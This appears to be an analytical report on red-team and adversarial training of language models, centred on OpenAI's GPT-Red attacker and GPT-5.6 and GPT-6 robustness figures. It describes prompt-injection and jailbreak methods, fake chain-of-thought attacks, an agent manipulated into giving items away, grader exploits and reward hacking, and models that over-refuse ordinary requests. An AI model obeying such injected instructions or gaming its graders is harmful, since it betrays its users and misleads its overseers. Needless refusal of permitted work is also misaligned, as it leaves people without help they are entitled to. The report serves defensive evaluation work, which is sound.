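# Checking whether robustness from red-team training survives capability tests, other safety tests and independent attack

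## How red-team training works and why its gains need checking

Red teaming an AI model means attacking it on purpose to find inputs that make it misbehave. The attacker may be a person or another model. Developers of large language models use the results to learn where a model is weak. They also train the model on the attacks so that it learns to resist them, which researchers call adversarial training. Developers often report that the new model resists attack far better without getting worse in other ways.

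In 2026 OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, present the model as OpenAI's most robust to date against one important class of attack. In the system card (the published safety report) for the later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes new robustness training, a replay of old attacks and further rounds of automated red teaming.

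### From Cold War exercises to automated attackers

The term "red teaming" comes from the US military. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces it to 1960s simulations used to anticipate Soviet threats. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, defines red teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products", and *STAR* (2024) uses the same definition. Testers assess a system's overall risks and also record which inputs cause which failures. Those records can later be used as training data.

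Early red teams for language models were people who wrote attacks by hand. The AI company Anthropic released 38,961 of these attacks, against models of up to 52 billion parameters, with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger, but the other types of model in the study did not.

Human attackers are expensive, which limits how many attacks a developer can collect and how varied they are. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a language model as the attacker instead. The model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier flagged the offensive answers. Half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the attacking model for questions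 that drew such replies, and the rate rose above 40%. By then, however, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacking model had learned to keep asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible. A chatbot trained on that collection would have learned mainly to handle that one question. A milder setting of the same method produced questions about as difficult and as varied as those of paid human adversaries.

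### What the attacks try to do

Red teams now look for much more than offensive replies. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its policy forbids, such as assistance with malware. A direct prompt injection is a user's message that tries to override higher-priority instructions, such as those from the company that built the application. An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks, and an indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output. The attacker is whoever wrote the page or email, and the agent's user may be honest.

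The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces many of these weaknesses to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. An attacker who controls some of the data can write instructions into it, much as attackers have done to databases for decades. The categories sometimes overlap. For example, if a developer puts its safety rules in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of a conversation), a jailbreak is also a direct prompt injection.

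One remedy is the instruction hierarchy, an order of priority among messages that developers train a model to respect. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, put system messages first, then those of the developer, the user and finally the tools. They also give an exact rule. Start with all possible responses and take the roles in order of rank. For each role, keep only the responses that also satisfy its instructions, unless that would leave none, in which case ignore the role's instructions and move on. If B is the set of permitted responses and C the set that satisfies role i, then

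B(i) = B(i−1) ∩ C(i) if the two sets overlap, and B(i) = B(i−1) if they do not.

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN. The model should still answer in French if a user asks it to, because it can do so without revealing the PIN. But it should refuse a request for the PIN itself, because no answer can satisfy both that request and the system message.

### One training step

Guo and colleagues built a training set around this rule. Each task has a high-priority instruction, an empty slot for a lower-priority message, and a short Python program that can grade any response. For example, the system message might contain a PIN and an instruction not to reveal it. The user's message fills the slot, and the program checks whether the response reveals the PIN.

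An attacking model without safety guardrails writes the text that fills the slot. It drafts a message, tries it on the current version of the model in training (the defender), receives the grade, and revises the draft until it stops or runs out of tries. The defender then answers the prompt containing the final draft several times, because its output varies, and the program grades every answer. If it keeps the secret in three of four answers, those three each get a reward of 1 and the leak gets 0. A policy-gradient update, the standard step in reinforcement learning, then adjusts the defender's weights to make answers like the safe ones more likely and answers like the leak less likely. This makes the defender slightly better, so the next attack has to be slightly better to succeed.

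In this method the attacking model's weights stay fixed, whereas GPT-Red learns along with its defenders. Guo and colleagues chose a Python program as grader instead of a language model because a defender can learn to exploit a language model's grading mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. They had to leave jailbreaks out of the training tasks because a program cannot grade them objectively. They also mixed in ordinary tasks, such as writing and tool use, to keep the model from losing capability.

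### What an attack success rate measures

Developers usually report progress as an attack success rate, which is commonly defined in two ways. The rate per attempt is the share of attempts that succeed. The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, where a scenario is one setting with one goal for the attacker. If a red team makes ten attempts in each of ten scenarios and succeeds once in each of five scenarios, the rate is 5% per attempt and 50% per scenario.

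The gap widens with persistence. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, calculate that a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 98% chance of at least one success over 392 attempts. They took the number 392 from a published comparison that reported 89% success for one jailbreak method, which had 392 attempts at each prompt, and 31% for a rival that had only one. In their own experiment with two Llama 2 chat models, the success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% under most sampling settings, while the rate for at least one success in 49 attempts rose as they made the output more random. The added randomness gave more prompts a small chance of success instead of almost none, and repeated attempts made at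 least one success on those prompts more likely. Even within one paper, success rate can be defined in different ways. Wallace and colleagues count instances with at least one success in one experiment and average over attempts in another.

Graders add errors of their own. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α)).

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50%. A judge scores each system with 80% accuracy but makes different kinds of mistake on the two, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The same could happen between an old model and its retrained successor if the training changed how the model words its answers.

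Even when measured perfectly, attack success rate doesn't show whether a model is still useful. Suppose a developer sends two models the same 100 attacks and 100 ordinary requests. The first model resists 95 of the attacks and completes 90 of the requests. The second returns the same refusal to all 200 messages. The second model scores better on attack success rate alone, with 0% against 5% for the first.

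Training can push a model in this direction. In the PIN task above, a flat refusal earns full marks. Guo and colleagues designed other tasks to discourage the shortcut "if you see a password, refuse". *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) discusses an earlier method, R2D2. R2D2's developers had to add a separate training objective on ordinary conversations to stop the model from refusing every prompt. Even so, an R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when the user asked politely. Polite wording also got the model to comply with a harmful request.

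An agent that encounters a planted instruction should ignore it and finish the user's task. Refusing to continue is a poor defence, because anyone who can put text on a web page the agent reads could then shut it down. That outcome fits NIST's definition of a different attack, the availability breakdown.

### What robustness cost image classifiers

Useless robustness of this sort appeared earlier in image classifiers, the systems on which researchers first developed adversarial training. There an attack is a change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the classifier name the wrong object. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the training problem as

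min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, L the loss (a measure of error) and S the set of changes the attacker may make. E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the change δ that does most damage. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights so that even the worst change does little. The PIN example has the same two layers, with an attacking model doing the inner search.

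On CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, a network given ordinary training labelled 95.2% of unaltered images correctly. After adversarial training, it labelled 87.3% correctly, and only 45.8% under the strongest attack the team tried. On handwritten digits, accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 99.2% to 98.8%. When the permitted changes were large, networks trained against a weak, single-step attack overfitted to it and had no resistance to a stronger one. Very small networks trained against the strong attack gave every image the same label, so no attack could change their answers, just as no attack can succeed against a model that refuses everything.

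Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that making a classifier robust can unavoidably reduce its accuracy. In their example, a classifier must guess whether a label is +1 or −1. One strong feature, itself either +1 or −1, matches the label 95% of the time. Thousands of weak features are mostly noise, each with a slight lean towards the correct label. With 10,000 weak features and a lean of 0.03, their average gives the right answer more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06, twice the lean, can reverse all the leans, which makes the average wrong more than 99% of the time but hardly changes the strong feature.

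A classifier can therefore rely on the strong feature and be right 95% of the time with or without an attack, or it can also use the weak features and gain accuracy that an attacker can take away. The theorem shows that if the strong feature is right with probability p, a classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ (δ is now an error rate) has accuracy under attack of at most δ × p/(1 − p). For p = 0.95 and ordinary accuracy of 99%, accuracy under attack is at most 19%. More data does not raise this limit, because the limit comes from the data's structure.

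Experimental results were more mixed. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when training examples were scarce, particularly on handwritten digits, but lowered it on the full datasets. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 classifiers and found that smaller changes to an image were generally enough to make the more accurate ones misclassify it.

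These results do not transfer directly to language models. The theorem concerns an attacker who corrupts the features that make the classifier accurate. A prompt injection often adds an instruction and leaves the rest of the task intact, and a model can learn to ignore a command in a stranger's email without losing anything it needs for algebra. For images, the set S is also limited to a small region around the original. A person who writes an attack in words faces no such limit, so robustness is harder to define and to train for.

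The limited evidence from language models is mixed. Xhonneux and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial training improved the performance of BERT-type models, which mostly classify text. In their own experiments with four open chat models, one of their training methods lowered scores marginally on multiple-choice exams and by about one point out of ten on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. When they varied the settings of a second method on one model, Gemma, the results ranged from highly robust versions that were no longer useful to less robust versions that were slightly more useful than the original. A developer who reports no loss could therefore be right, but no one can establish that in advance from theory.

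### Four questions for a robustness claim

The claim that a model resists attacks better without getting worse in any other way has four parts, and any one of them can be false while the others are true.

The image results are reason enough to run the same capability tests before and after red-team training each time, to check whether the model has become less capable.

Capability scores do not show whether a model is as helpful after red-team training as it was before. The R2D2 model, which refused to tell a story, scored slightly higher on standard benchmarks than the model Xhonneux and colleagues trained to replace it.

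Training a model to resist prompt injection might make it more or less safe in other respects, and only separate safety tests can show which. A grader that checks for a leaked PIN, for example, doesn't score how well the model handles a question about self-harm.

Red-team training may not protect a model against attacks it was not trained on. Wallace and colleagues warn that models quickly overfit to the patterns in a limited set of attacks and stay vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. Mądry's networks overfit in this way when trained on a one-step attack. A low success rate for familiar attacks therefore does not rule out a high one for new attacks.

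## What OpenAI reported about GPT-Red and GPT-5.6

OpenAI claims that training on GPT-Red's attacks made GPT-5.6 much harder to hijack by prompt injection and left its ordinary abilities intact. It has published detailed figures on prompt injection, but only a short statement without figures on ordinary abilities. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol (the most capable), Terra (a cheaper option) and Luna (the fastest and cheapest). Most of the claims are about Sol.

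### How GPT-Red learned to attack

GPT-Red is a language model that Wallace and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, starting from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. They used roughly as much computing power as recent GPT-5 models received for reinforcement learning. GPT-Red trained against a pool of defender models that were also learning, a method called self-play.

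Suppose a user asks an office assistant to find and summarise a company's notes on a product. One round of training would go as follows.

1. The training system samples an environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one defender from the pool.
2. It picks the place where the attack will go and a goal for the attacker. Here GPT-Red may rewrite one search result, and its goal is to make the assistant send a simulated access key to an outside address. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original text of the search result.
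3. GPT-Red drafts an attack and tests it. A tool puts the draft into the search result, runs the defender and returns a record of what the defender did. GPT-Red revises and tests again until it settles on a version or runs out of time. The system discards these trial runs and keeps only the final attack.
4. Programs and language-model judges check whether the final attack is valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
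5. The system puts the attack into the search result, and the defender carries on with its task from there.
6. The system works out a reward for each side. It checks whether the assistant sent the key and whether it finished the summary.
7. A reinforcement-learning update adjusts the weights of both models.

The validity check stops GPT-Red from winning by forging parts of the conversation that no real attacker controls. GPT-Red may change only a single tool response or a few files that an outsider could plausibly have written. It may not change, for example, the file in which a user gives a coding agent standing instructions. Some environments also require the attack to keep the format of a real tool response or stay under a length limit.

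GPT-Red's testing tool often reports the probability the defender assigned to each token it produced, which can show how close a failed draft attack came to working. Most outside attackers don't have this information.

The rewards bear directly on the problem of useless robustness. In simplified form, let a be 1 if the attack reaches its goal and 0 if it does not, and let v be 1 if the attack is valid and 0 otherwise. The attacker's reward is then

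v × a.

If the reward were only 1 − a, a defender could get full reward by abandoning the task, so Wallace and colleagues also check whether it completed the task. They don't give a formula for combining the two checks, so it is hard to tell how heavily the training penalises a defender that gives up.

A program usually grades direct injections, as in *IH-Challenge*, and the attacker's gain is often the defender's loss. GPT-Red also trained on jailbreaks, where a judge scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. It trained less on jailbreaks, attacks spread over several messages and attacks hidden in images, and Wallace and colleagues plan to extend its training in all three.

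Attackers trained in this way also learn to exploit faults in the grader. In one task, the system message forbade emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grading program would count the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues describe such prompts as a common trick. Counting these successes makes the defender look weaker than it is.

### Evidence for the method

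Wallace and colleagues tested parts of the design separately. Using a fixed attacker, they compared independent attempts with the same number of sequential attempts, each of which could build on the results of the last. The attacker broke the defender in more cases when it worked sequentially, and the gap grew with the number of attempts.

They then trained a smaller GPT-5 model as a defender against different attackers: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its drafts, and a model that learned through self-play. The defender improved fastest and ended up most robust when trained against the self-play attacker, as measured on direct injections not used in training.

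The number of defenders also affected which attacks the attacker found. When the team used a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attack. With many defenders, it had to look for the weaknesses of each. In one experiment, the team trained an attacker against nine fixed models, then replayed the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. Some of these attacks failed, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to their targets.

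The comparison of attackers kept the starting defender the same and changed only the attacker, so it is good evidence that self-play produces more robust models than a fixed attacker does. However, Wallace and colleagues report only the defenders' robustness, so the experiment doesn't show whether the most robust one was also less capable or refused more often.

### How the attacks entered GPT-5.6's training

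According to OpenAI's post of 15 July 2026 announcing GPT-Red, the company trained GPT-Red against other models, then used the finished attacker to generate prompt injections for GPT-5.6. OpenAI included these attacks in GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning, alongside a wide range of ordinary and safety tasks. It keeps GPT-Red internal so that malicious users cannot get hold of it.

The team built most of the environments from ordinary training tasks, such as web searches and coding jobs. It interrupted each task at one tool response and let GPT-Red rewrite part of the text. The original task stayed in place, so the grader could still check whether the model finished it. In principle, GPT-5.6 could practise useful work and resistance to attack in the same exercise.

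For indirect injections, Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often each succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing.

Earlier versions of GPT-Red supplied attacks for previous models. The paper dates this practice to GPT-5.2, and the post dates it to GPT-5.3. Either way, GPT-5.5 had been through similar training, so it cannot show how a model performs without that training. Differences between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 reflect both a stronger attacker and everything else OpenAI changed between the two releases.

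For direct injections, Wallace and colleagues use GPT-5.1 as the baseline. It had substantial robustness training but was not trained on attacks from a strong automated red-teamer. This avoids the problem of earlier GPT-Red versions, but the models compared are several releases apart. Isolating GPT-Red's effect would require a second GPT-5.6 trained in the same way but without GPT-Red's attacks, and Wallace and colleagues report no such model.

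### How strong the attacker is

OpenAI's announcement reports that in a test of indirect prompt injection, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. Both attacked GPT-5.1, so these figures don't measure GPT-5.6's robustness. The scenarios came from an internal copy of a public competition, and their settings and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

The post presents the comparison as a count of scenarios, but Wallace and colleagues describe it in the paper as an average attack success rate, so the exact count behind the 84% is not entirely clear.

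Some of GPT-Red's lead over people comes from a tool that let it test drafts on the target before submitting one. Wallace and colleagues tried the same scenarios with GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could test its drafts. GPT-Red still beat GPT-5.5 when both had the tool, so its training helped too. In a footnote, Wallace and colleagues warn that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

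OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on more realistic targets. Andon Labs had built an AI agent called Vendy to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practiced on a simulation and then attacked the real agent. It achieved all three of its assigned goals, getting Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

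In a second exercise, GPT-Red attacked a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini in ten scenarios that involved stealing data. GPT-5.5, also acting as the attacker, did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy scenarios, but only GPT-Red went on to succeed in harder ones. Together these results are good evidence that GPT-Red is a strong attacker, which matters because a low success rate against GPT-5.6 would mean little if the attacker were weak.

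### How often GPT-Red beats GPT-5.6

GPT-Red's direct injections succeed against Sol about 0.05% of the time. Its indirect injections succeed 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) took these figures from OpenAI's 3 August addition to its system card.

All of these figures are rates per attempt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines the rate as successful attacks divided by queries to the defender. GPT-Red therefore succeeded against Sol about once in every 2,000 queries with direct injections, and about once in every 27 with indirect ones.

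Comparing these rates with the 84% does not show how much better GPT-5.6 is than GPT-5.1, because the 84% counts scenarios and these rates count queries. If each query had an independent 3.77% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 32% over ten queries and 98% over 100. At the 0.05% rate for direct injections, it would be about 5% over 100 queries.

This rough calculation is probably too pessimistic. The same average could come from a few scenarios in which attacks often work and many in which they never do, in which case most scenarios would withstand any number of attempts. Still, The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* correctly points out that at a rate of 3.8%, a sizable number of attacks succeed over hundreds or thousands of attempts.

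Wallace and colleagues also compared the models more fairly, using the same measure for each. They ran GPT-Red against every model from GPT-5.3 onwards in the competition scenarios and averaged its success rate over attempts. The rate fell with every release, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. They add that the test leaves out the protections around a model in a real product, so it overstates what a real attacker would achieve. TechRepublic also cautions against reading the percentages as the probability of a breach in production.

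OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 had six times fewer failures on OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark than the company's best production model had four months earlier. The post does not name the earlier model, but The Hacker News (2026) identifies it as GPT-5.5 without giving a source.

The post also doesn't give the two failure rates behind this ratio, so the sixfold fall could be from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%. If the benchmark is the same test that produced the 0.05%, the older model failed on only about 0.3% of attacks, and the improvement is about 0.25 percentage points.

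The change is much larger for fake chain-of-thought attacks, a class of direct injection in which the attacker's text imitates the model's own reasoning. The model may then act on that text as if it were its own thoughts. An early version of GPT-Red discovered the method. In the paper's test, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

GPT-5.6 therefore still failed on about 4% of them, about 80 times the overall rate for direct injections. Part of that 4% may be grading noise, which Wallace and colleagues say prevents any model from getting a perfect score on some tests. But the gap also shows how much an average depends on which attacks it includes.

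Changes to the grader may have lowered the direct rate as well. OpenAI revised the test environments for the August figures to remove ambiguity and make the grading harder to exploit. That should eliminate wins on technicalities, like the one with Chinese characters. But it also means that a drop from the rates on older versions of the test could be due to the new grading rather than an improvement in the model.

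### The claim that nothing else got worse

Near the end of its post, OpenAI acknowledges that a model can look safer by refusing more or by becoming less capable, and that such robustness is not useful. It says it tested general capabilities and ran a set of tasks designed to detect over-refusal. It reports the result in one sentence: "We find that all normal capabilities remain unaffected while significantly improving robustness." OpenAI concludes that GPT-5.6 has become better at resisting malicious instructions and does not simply refuse legitimate requests or misuse its tools.

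The post does not identify the capability tests or the model OpenAI compared with GPT-5.6, and it gives no scores. The missing comparison model matters most, because a comparison with an earlier release cannot establish that training left capabilities unaffected. If better data raised a model's score on a coding test by ten points and adversarial training lowered it by two, the new model would still score eight points higher than the old one, and the comparison would not reveal the loss.

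The paper gives no over-refusal or capability score for GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues write that they want the model to keep its general capabilities, and they list over-refusal among the things their evaluations measure, but all the results they report are about attacks. The appendix on evaluation describes six benchmarks, all for direct injection.

The passage that OpenAI added to the system card in August covers only attack success, but other parts of the card score the finished model on ordinary work. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions, Sol scored 60.5 and GPT-5.5 scored 51.8, both adjusted for answer length. So Sol is not weaker than GPT-5.5 across the board. The card doesn't show whether Sol would have scored higher without training on GPT-Red's attacks.

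The claim is still plausible, because OpenAI built most of the attacks into ordinary tasks, checked whether the model finished those tasks, and included plenty of training without attacks. The direct-injection tasks give more reason for doubt, because the model can pass some of them, such as the PIN task, by simply refusing. Training on them could therefore have made GPT-5.6 too cautious. OpenAI evidently saw this risk, since it designed tasks to test for over-refusal. Publishing the results of those tasks would be the simplest way to support the claim.

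### What readers could check at each date

OpenAI released its evidence over about six weeks, starting with a system card, dated 26 June 2026, for a preview of GPT-5.6. In the card, OpenAI reported that its safeguard testing included more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks. It also promised an updated card for the general release.

That card followed on 9 July. Its section on prompt injection contained two tests, both built from known attacks, and did not mention GPT-Red. One test hid attacks in the output of connectors, which link a model to outside services such as email. Sol resisted all of them, but OpenAI reported the same score for GPT-5.5 and 99.8% for GPT-5.4, so the test could not show an improvement over GPT-5.5.

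The other test used stronger attacks in search results and function calls (requests that a model sends to other software). Sol resisted 91.0% of these, compared with 69.7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI left the entry for GPT-5.5, Sol's immediate predecessor, blank, so in early July readers could see a solid gain over GPT-5.4 on old attacks but could not compare Sol with GPT-5.5.

The three models also ranked differently on this test than on the later one, so which is most robust depends on the attacks. Terra did best here, with 94.6%, and Luna did worst, with 89.7%. In the later test, which used GPT-Red's indirect injections, Luna did best and Sol did worst.

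OpenAI's post of 15 July introduced GPT-Red, gave the headline figures and made the claim about capabilities. It described the self-play method only in outline. The Decoder noticed that a chart in the post already showed about 3.8% of the stronger injections succeeding against Sol, and added that a paper with more details would follow.

The paper came out in the second half of July, no later than the 28th. Readers could now examine the training algorithm, the limits on the attacker and the results on attacks excluded from training, and judge whether the tests were well designed. They still could not repeat the main tests, because GPT-Red was not available outside OpenAI.

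On 3 August, 25 days after the system card first appeared, OpenAI added the GPT-Red results to it. The update gave exact rates for all three models, whereas the post had concentrated on Sol, and defined the rate in terms of queries to the defender.

Three days later OpenAI replaced the models in ChatGPT with new versions of Sol and Luna. Of the earlier tests, *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (OpenAI, 2026) repeats only the connector test, and it includes no GPT-Red results. The new Sol again scored 100% on the connector test, as had GPT-5.5 Instant, an earlier ChatGPT model.

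The rates published on 3 August therefore apply to the July versions of Sol and Luna, which stayed in use in the coding tool Codex and in ChatGPT Work. Agents work most with other people's files and messages in those products, so the figures still cover the settings where indirect injection is most dangerous. Readers had to assume that the robustness carried over to the versions in everyday ChatGPT.

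During this sequence, OpenAI never published the capability or over-refusal results mentioned in the July post, so in August, as in July, readers had only OpenAI's word for that part of the claim.

### The same tests on GPT-6

OpenAI continued the approach with GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted GPT-Red's indirect injections 99.79% of the time, again averaged over queries, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna. The table converts these figures into attacker success rates.

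| Model | Indirect injections that succeed | Queries per success, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 480 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | 35 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.20% | 24 |

Astra's failure rate is about one eighteenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a far bigger difference than any within the GPT-5.6 family. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections, and OpenAI considers that test saturated, meaning scores are too close to the maximum to show further progress. OpenAI had added the test to the system card only a month earlier. It also dropped the connector test and the search and function-calling test for the same reason.

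Part of Astra's gain may come from familiarity with GPT-Red, since OpenAI uses it both to train its models and to test them. Unless GPT-Red improves as fast as the models do, the test gets easier with each generation. An outside benchmark from the security company Gray Swan also shows a large improvement, though attacks succeed more often on it than in the GPT-Red test. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra.

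OpenAI writes that the smaller GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, are both substantially more robust to prompt injection than their predecessors. On direct injections, Cross reports 99.99% for GPT-6 Sol, the same as for Astra. On indirect injections, Cross's figures imply that GPT-6 Sol fails about a quarter less often than its predecessor, but that GPT-6 Luna fails more often than its predecessor, at 4.20% against 2.94%. The Luna result would contradict OpenAI's summary.

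The Luna figure may be unreliable. Cross took the indirect scores from a blog's analysis of the system card and dates the report to 7 October, although OpenAI dates that part of the card to 22 September. OpenAI may also have retested the old Luna under new conditions and obtained a different score, in which case the 2.94% from August would be the wrong figure to compare.

OpenAI's most recent results are for dots, agents based on Astra that it launched on 29 September. Dots run continuously, read incoming email and act through connected apps, so they encounter far more untrusted text than a chatbot does. OpenAI sent them 50,000 simulated emails in 100 test runs. GPT-Red wrote 16,600 of the emails, and none of its attacks succeeded. In a second test, GPT-Red repeatedly revised a single email, using the agent's responses as feedback. None of its 2,638 valid attempts across 100 separate chains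 succeeded.

The true success rate could still be above zero. If the 2,638 attempts were independent, zero successes would rule out a rate above about 0.11% per attempt, with 95% confidence. But attempts within a chain build on one another, so it is safer to count chains. Zero successes in 100 chains rule out only rates above about 3% per chain, and a rate just below that would still matter for an agent that reads email all day.

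Human red-teamers also tested dots, posing as coworkers and online services. All their attempts to send data from a company address to an outside one failed. But early testing revealed weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and in when they asked the user for confirmation. OpenAI changed its confirmation policies and retested some of the scenarios. It launched dots while still working on known vulnerabilities, citing the conditions an attacker would need to exploit them.

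## Comparing general capability before and after the training

To measure how much adversarial training reduces general capability, a developer needs two models that differ only in that training. The developer gives both models the same questions under the same conditions, then reports the difference between their scores and how much of it could be due to chance. OpenAI gave none of these details when it said that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities remain unaffected. Several research teams have published such comparisons for other models, and they mostly found small changes in knowledge and reasoning but larger losses in conversation and in following detailed instructions.

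### Choosing the baseline

The usual method is to train a copy of a finished model on attacks and compare it with the original. Guo and colleagues did this with GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, and called the trained copy GPT-5-Mini-R. Because the copy starts from the original's weights, any difference between them comes from the extra training or from chance. But the extra training usually includes more than attacks. The ordinary tasks that Guo and colleagues mixed in, for example, could have hidden a loss in capability by making up for it.

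A matched baseline removes this ambiguity. The developer trains a second copy on the same ordinary tasks with the same settings but no attacks, then compares the two copies. Suppose a training run contains 100,000 tasks, of which 10,000 include attacks. If the second copy trains on only the other 90,000, the comparison shows whether training on attacks reduced capability. If 10,000 more ordinary tasks replace the attack tasks, the comparison also reflects the ordinary training that the attacks displaced. Most of the attacks in GPT-5.6's training were inside ordinary tasks, so OpenAI could get an even closer match by keeping those tasks and deleting the planted instructions.

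A second full training run may cost too much for a large model. The developer can instead branch off late in training or run the comparison on a smaller model, though a small model's results may not hold for a larger one. In one experiment described below, a model with 3 billion parameters lost several points, while one with 14 billion lost none.

Comparing a new release with the previous one takes far fewer resources but, as with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, other improvements can hide a loss of capability caused by the training. Google had this problem with Gemini. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how the team inserted attacks from an automated red team into conversations where the model uses tools, then trained the model to imitate safe responses. To limit any loss of quality, they kept those responses as close as possible to what the baseline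 model would have written. They also used reinforcement learning.

The team used this procedure in developing Gemini 2.5, so from that point the paper reports results for Gemini 2.5 instead of Gemini 2.0. The two models differ in many other ways. Keeping the responses close to the baseline's is a sensible precaution, but showing whether it worked requires a matched comparison.

### Choosing the tests

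Adversarial training could damage some abilities but not others, so the tests should cover knowledge, reasoning, coding, instruction following and long agent tasks. Instruction following is probably at greater risk than knowledge, because training on prompt injections teaches a model to ignore some instructions, and it may start to ignore legitimate ones too.

Long agent tasks matter because small losses in accuracy compound over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes about 36% of tasks that need 50 correct steps in a row. At 97%, it finishes about 22%. A one-point drop in per-step accuracy, which would be hard to detect on short questions, lowers the completion rate by about 15 points.

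The tests also have to be hard enough, because a saturated benchmark can hide a serious loss. Suppose a test has 490 easy questions that both models answer correctly and 10 hard ones. The baseline misses 2 of the hard questions and the trained model misses 4, so the score falls only from 99.6% to 99.2%. On a test made up entirely of such hard questions, the score would fall from 80% to 60%.

A test that is too hard also hides losses. If every question has four options, guessing scores 25%, so a model that starts at 33% can drop only about eight points, however much capability it loses.

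### Keeping the conditions the same

Both models need the same prompts, tools and time limits, because the set-up can greatly affect scores. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, scored 45.7% on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.2% for the same model. The second paper used 300 questions and asked the model to write its answer between two tags, whereas the first used the default settings of a standard testing program. This gap of almost 30 points is larger than nearly all the losses these teams were looking for, so changing the prompt between the "before" and "after" tests could hide a real loss or create a false one.

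The developer should also set the same limit on reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does before it answers, for the trained model and the baseline, and report how much text each one produced. If the trained model matches the baseline's score only by thinking twice as long, the training has made it more expensive to use.

Protections around the model can also affect the result. Guo and colleagues tried several, such as a second model that rewrites answers to follow the instruction hierarchy better. Some made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust and only slightly less capable. On GPT-5-Mini-R, they added little robustness and reduced capability more, and some made the model both less robust and less capable. A developer should therefore keep such protections on for both models or off for both.

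### Reporting the difference with its uncertainty

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies the statistics of experimental design to model evaluations. Its example compares two invented models on tests of mathematical reasoning, Python coding and school mathematics in several languages. One model may score higher only because a test happened to contain questions that suited it, so the developer needs to know how much the difference in scores could vary by chance.

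Suppose the baseline answers 400 of 500 questions correctly and the trained model answers 390. The trained model gets 30 questions wrong that the baseline got right, and gets 20 right that the baseline got wrong. On the other 450 they agree. Score each question −1 if the trained model lost it, +1 if it gained it and 0 if nothing changed. The average is

d = (20 − 30) / 500 = −0.02,

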